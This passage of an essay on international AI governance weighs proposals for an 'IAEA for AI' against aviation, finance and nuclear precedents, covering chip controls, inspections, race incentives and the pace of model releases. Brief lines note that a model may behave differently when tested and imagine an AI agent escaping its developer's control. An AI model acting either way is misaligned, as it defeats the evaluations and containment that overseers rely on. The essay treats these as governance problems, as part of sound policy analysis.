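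China's participation is the other difficulty. Belfield thinks the agency would most likely be made up of American allies, given US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger about chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could not reassure its members about Chinese models. He argues that the chip agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls do not. This is a fair point, but it depends on the United States agreeing to sell chips to a rival whenever the agency approved. Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for such sales, so under their version China could admit the inspectors and still get no chips.

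Völkerrechtsblog published a design for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based on China's proposal of July 2025. The body would be founded by treaty and would harmonise standards, monitor compliance and help countries share technology. A treaty would give it a clearer legal basis than the other designs have, but the governments that disagree most would have to agree to it.

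### From testing to inspections in five phases

Belfield also describes how governments could move from the institutes' tests to an inspecting agency. He wrote his paper in September 2024, before the Network's launch, so readers can now compare the first phases he describes with what happened.

| Phase | Plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National institutes test the next generation of models | Britain's institute does this regularly |
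| 2 | The Network shares information and tests models jointly | Three joint exercises and one guidance document, but no secretariat |
| 3 | Governments agree on safeguards at AI summits | Several declarations, but no common risk thresholds |
| 4 | Monitoring of compliance begins, first from published documents and then from remote checks on chips | Researchers have compared company documents, but the Network has no monitoring role |
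| 5 | Inspectors try out audits of data centres | No international body can require one |

The plan has no mechanism for moving from the third phase to the fourth. Through the third phase, governments can act with the powers they already have and the access that companies choose to give. Anyone can do the first part of phase four, which involves reading what companies have published. But an agency needs the owner's permission or a legal right to monitor chips or enter a data centre. None of the five phases includes a treaty or law that would create this right, and none provides for founding or funding the agency.

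Belfield expects the early structures to themselves create pressure to close loopholes and stop countries from undercutting each other. This happened with the Joint Aviation Authorities, but they could turn to the EU's legislature, and few of the informal groups that Vabulas and Snidal counted ever acquired a treaty.

He also points out that the IAEA acquired its powers gradually. It adopted its first safeguards in 1961, four years after its founding, and they applied only to small reactors. The NPT gave it a much larger role in 1968, a model agreement on inspections followed in the early 1970s, and a protocol in 1997 widened inspectors' access. Critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite think AI is developing too fast for an agency to grow this gradually. Belfield might reply that a weak agency today could be stronger by the time it was needed.

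However, the IAEA's founding treaty provided for safeguards and inspections, and governments later decided how much to use those powers. Belfield's proposal would have governments try inspections first and leaves open when, or whether, they would agree to be bound by them.

Access to chips could give the agency leverage, because a company that wanted more chips would have a reason to let inspectors in. But the chip agreement also depends on the agency to decide who has complied, because in the agreement's last phase members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency or do not meet its safeguards. In the nuclear case, the IAEA came 11 years before the NPT.

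A few governments could get around this by starting without an agency. The supply of advanced chips depends on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their governments could agree to allow large sales only to countries that accept certain inspections, and could hire the inspectors themselves. This would not require China's consent or a UN vote, but it would require the support of the United States, whose government opposes a global regulator and whose companies would be among the first inspected.

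## Where comparisons with aviation, finance and nuclear energy fail

Most designs for an international AI safety body copy an existing institution. Supporters can cite safe air travel, or the small number of countries with nuclear weapons, as evidence of what a copy might achieve. That reasoning holds only if whatever made the original effective is also present in AI.

### What a useful comparison has to share

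A comparison supports a forecast when the new case shares the mechanism that made the earlier institution work and the conditions that mechanism needs. Other similarities add little. Speed cameras, for example, slow drivers down because the police can trace a car's owner from its number plate. In a town whose cars had no plates, drivers would soon ignore the cameras, however closely its roads resembled those of the next town. Similarly, AI and nuclear technology may both be catastrophically dangerous, but this doesn't tell us whether inspectors of AI systems would find anything.

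Critics of these comparisons have to meet the same test, so a difference between the technologies matters only if it would stop the mechanism from working. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argued that AI and nuclear technology are very different in kind. They surely are, but that alone doesn't show that the mechanism would fail.

Nuclear non-proliferation is also hard to copy because nobody knows for certain why it worked. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although the knowledge spread early and even countries of modest means could build a bomb with enough dedication. Inspections may explain this restraint, but so may American protection of allies or pressure from the superpowers. If protection was the main cause, creating an AI inspectorate would copy the wrong part of the system.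 Researchers also have only one nuclear age to study, so they cannot compare it with one that had no inspections.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many do not need the two fields to be closely alike. Some borrow terms for describing rivalry between great powers, some use nuclear history to identify mistakes to avoid, and others show that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. These uses hold up even if the fields differ, because they do not predict that an institution will work. The claim that an "IAEA for AI" would succeed is such a prediction, so it does depend on the fields being closely alike.

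The table compares the sectors on six features, with some simplification.

| Feature | Aviation | Finance | Nuclear energy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Wreckage and flight records | Accounts, but also banks' own risk models | Material that inspectors can weigh and sample | Test scores that depend on the method |
| Object of control | Aircraft, airlines and pilots | Licensed banks | Scarce physical material | Chips, which are countable, and model weights, which anyone can copy |
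| Effect of a rival's accident | Can ground the same aircraft everywhere | Losses can spread | Threatens the whole industry | Could hurt everyone, but moving first may still pay |
| Who can penalise a country | Countries that restrict its airlines | Banks that refuse its business | Suppliers and the Security Council | Chip suppliers and large markets, though hardly against the leaders |
| Concentration | Many airlines, few makers of large jets | Many banks, few major currencies | Five recognised nuclear powers | Few developers, mostly in two countries |
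| Pace | New aircraft types take years | Products can change quickly | The basic materials do not change | New models arrive every few months |

### Measurement

An air crash leaves wreckage and usually a flight recorder, and investigators can compare the crash with records of millions of uneventful flights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with AI, where systems are new, opaque and quick to change, and nobody knows all the ways they can fail.

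Inspectors from different countries can weigh the same uranium and get the same answer, but two institutes in the Network's first joint test got scores 6.5 points apart for the same model on the same maths questions until they fixed their software. A model may also behave differently during a test, whereas uranium weighs the same whether or not anyone is checking, even though a government can hide it from inspectors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an agency copied from the IAEA without a solution to this kind of problem would lack the original's "epistemic foundation", its grounds for believing what it finds.

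Even a reliable test can miss rare failures. Suppose evaluators try 3,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and never succeed. They can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below about one in 1,000, so ten million similar attempts by users could still succeed as many as 10,000 times. Airlines introduce a new aircraft type gradually, so some faults appear while few people are exposed. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within months (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*).

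The contrast with nuclear energy can be overstated, though. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that discovering Iraq's covert programme and Iran's nuclear work depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Weighing and sampling material helped only once inspectors knew where to go.

Finance is a better comparison here because bank regulators have long worked with risk estimates that depend on the method used. The Basel Committee limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models, and an AI body could similarly require a standard test alongside the developer's own. But regulators can eventually check whether a bank's estimates were too low by comparing them with its losses, while a developer may replace an AI model before anyone learns whether the test was right.

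### Material that inspectors can count

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, describes nuclear safeguards as giving confidence that nobody has diverted material to weapons. This works because plutonium taken for a bomb is missing from the storeroom. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a count would show nothing missing. Inspectors also cannot recall weights once a developer has published them.

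In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) call the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. They also expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually with the chip industries of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

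Belfield replies that this criticism confuses a trained model with the process of training it. The model is software, but training a frontier model takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, likewise argued that checks on AI could become about as manageable as those in nuclear arms control if they focused on hardware. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips but were more cautious. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no close parallel to the release of model weights.

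The reply is convincing for large training runs, as long as frontier models still need them. Suppose a frontier model takes 100,000 chips and 90 days to train, and better methods halve the required computation every year. After three years, 12,500 chips could train an equivalent model in the same time, so inspectors would have to watch many more data centres. A cluster can also be reused as soon as it finishes training a model, whereas each extra bomb needs more plutonium.

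Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better methods will make any fixed limit out of date. They propose that experts lower the limit when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. This brings back some of the measurement problem in a milder form, because comparing two models on the same test is easier than deciding whether either is dangerous.

Horowitz and Kahn raise two further objections that counting chips would not resolve. First, a country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, but AI becomes more useful by degrees, so an AI treaty has no obvious threshold to use. They allow that a future superintelligence might create one. Second, AI is useful across the whole economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most countries would sacrifice much more by giving up advanced AI than by giving up reactors.

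### Incentives after an accident

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Airlines share some of this risk, since regulators may ground an aircraft type everywhere after a crash. By contrast, an AI developer that moves first may win customers, investment and a technical lead.

A major AI accident would probably hurt every developer too, but the prospect of a shared loss may not be enough to make any one developer careful.

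Suppose five developers compete, and one can gain $10 billion by skipping some tests and releasing its model early. Doing so raises the chance of a major accident by 2 percentage points, and an accident would cost each developer $200 billion. The developer that rushes adds $4 billion to its expected losses, so it still expects a net gain of $6 billion. But it adds $20 billion to the group's total expected losses. If all five rush, each faces an expected loss of about $20 billion, and none gets a lead.

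The comparison with nuclear energy fails mainly because the potential gain from AI is so large, even if the shared risk is just as real. If the gain were only $1 billion, nobody would rush. Nuclear operators are closer to that case, because a company that skimps on maintenance saves some money but does not take over the electricity industry. They also had a regulator that could close a careless plant.

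In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, columnist Andreas Kluth thinks the situation may have moved beyond the prisoner's dilemma. He prefers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but a crash is worse for both. If developers expected a crash, each would rather slow down, even if its rival kept going. Better evidence about the danger could then change their behaviour even without penalties. But each side may wait for the other to give way, and Kluth worries that they could crash by accident.

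The AI industry has not yet had a shared loss comparable to Three Mile Island. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian report on an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes the AI incidents of 2026 as unlikely to produce lasting political pressure by themselves. Belfield thinks AI summits and scientific reports can help governments agree on the danger without a disaster. The reports now exist, but the US government still rejects a global regulator.

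### Who would refuse a leading AI state?

Grey-listing and the restrictions on Thai airlines put pressure on countries that depended on foreign banks and airports. In AI, the leading state is currently the one that can refuse access to others. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, it allowed about 100 American institutions to use the model again. European officials could complain about depending on Washington's decisions, but they could not reverse them.

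The EU has some power because it can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but doing so would deny its own companies a product their competitors could use. The Netherlands could in theory withhold chip-making machines from the United States, and Taiwan could withhold chips. But American companies design many of those chips, and Taiwan relies on American military support, so neither government is likely to try.

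Nuclear governance has never solved the problem of enforcing rules against powerful states. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* points out that states with nuclear weapons or a veto in the Security Council can shield themselves and their allies, and that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with limited consequences. The treaty mainly stopped other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The most dangerous AI models will probably appear first in the countries that lead AI development, and a regime copied from nuclear governance would be weakest in those countries.

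### Few developers, two governments

An agreement among a few companies in two countries should be easier to negotiate and monitor than one among hundreds of airlines. It would also involve very few decision-makers. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of frontier AI companies to the US president, who alone can order the launch of American nuclear weapons. Gibbons considers this concentration of decision-making dangerous, but it also means that persuading a few people could change a lot.

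Either the US or Chinese government can block an agreement by refusing to join, because an agreement without either country leaves out a large part of frontier AI. In a group of 50 countries, the others can often go ahead when one refuses.

Rival states can still create an institution together. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the IAEA began in 1957, during a tense phase of the Cold War. In 1946 the United States had proposed a more ambitious plan for international control of atomic energy, the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* reports that China has recently interpreted calls for an AI slowdown in much the same way.

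Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. If this is right, the United States and China may agree to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists or smaller states well before they agree to restrain themselves. This could be valuable, but it would not slow the race between them.

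AI also differs from the nuclear case in that private companies do most of the development. A government has to be able to control its own companies before it can promise another government what they will do. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is the more urgent task. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, publicly opposed global control of AI in July 2026, according to RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency.

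### The problem of pace

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, had GPT-5.6 ready by June and released another model in September. That is about one model every two and a half months. At that rate, it would release the following numbers of models in the time that earlier institutions took to change.

| Change | Time taken | OpenAI models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Forum relaunched as the Financial Stability Board | 5 months | 2 |
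| EU financial authorities opened after the de Larosière report | Just under 2 years | 9 |
| ICAO's audits became mandatory after members complained | 7 years | 34 |
| IAEA created after the first American plan for international control | 11 years | 53 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force after the same plan | 24 years | 115 |
| JAA gave way to EASA | 33 years | 158 |

Some of these models would be minor updates, and OpenAI may not keep releasing them at this rate. Even so, only the changes in finance happened quickly enough that officials working at the same pace on AI would finish while the models they started with were still fairly recent.

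Rules can also become outdated while governments are still negotiating them. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in 14 years, or about 4.5 per year. If that rate continued, the largest training run two years from now would use about 20 times as much computing power as a limit set at today's largest run. The EU has partly prepared for this, since the Commission can update the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law.

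The nuclear agency could develop slowly because plutonium behaved the same way in 1970 as in 1946. An AI body would need to revise its tests much more often, but some of its rules could last longer, such as a right to enter data centres or a deadline for reporting incidents, because new models do not make them obsolete. The pace of AI development is therefore a strong objection to writing detailed test methods into a treaty, but a weaker one to a treaty that settles who may inspect what.

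### Comparisons that work for narrower purposes

The comparison with aviation holds up best for investigating incidents. Crash investigators improve safety by finding out what happened and telling everyone who operates similar equipment. AI agents can leave detailed logs, and investigators can run the same model again, although it may not behave identically. Several companies build similar systems, so one company's accident may teach the others something. The main thing the AI Network lacks is the NTSB's legal right to the evidence. Ortega, another researcher in Hatz's review, suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report. That would make it harder to dismiss an embarrassing incident.

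To judge nuclear regulation, we would need to know how many accidents would have happened without it. Homeland Security News Wire is therefore wrong to present the accidents that happened despite regulation as a sign that regulation would do little for AI safety.

Shared test methods also have useful precedents, such as the drug regulators' ICH. Horowitz and Kahn favour models like ICAO, the International Telecommunication Union and the US Food and Drug Administration for AI. But the FDA can keep a drug off the American market, so it is a poor precedent for relying on voluntary standards alone. The precedents support a common format but give little reason to expect developers to follow an expensive safety standard that nobody enforces.

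Accascina defends the nuclear comparison for another purpose, reassuring countries that have no frontier developers. The IAEA works inside nuclear facilities and gives people elsewhere information that their own governments could not collect. British and American institutes already test frontier models, and Accascina asks why the UN's other 191 members should not have the same assurance. The two institutes could share more findings without a treaty, but they could not promise continued access to the models, because the companies grant it voluntarily.

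Nuclear history may also help decide what rivals should share first. Hatz summarises a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing more complex safety technologies required closer technical work and greater trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. By the same reasoning, a warning that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control should be easier to share than the details of the safeguards that failed to contain it.
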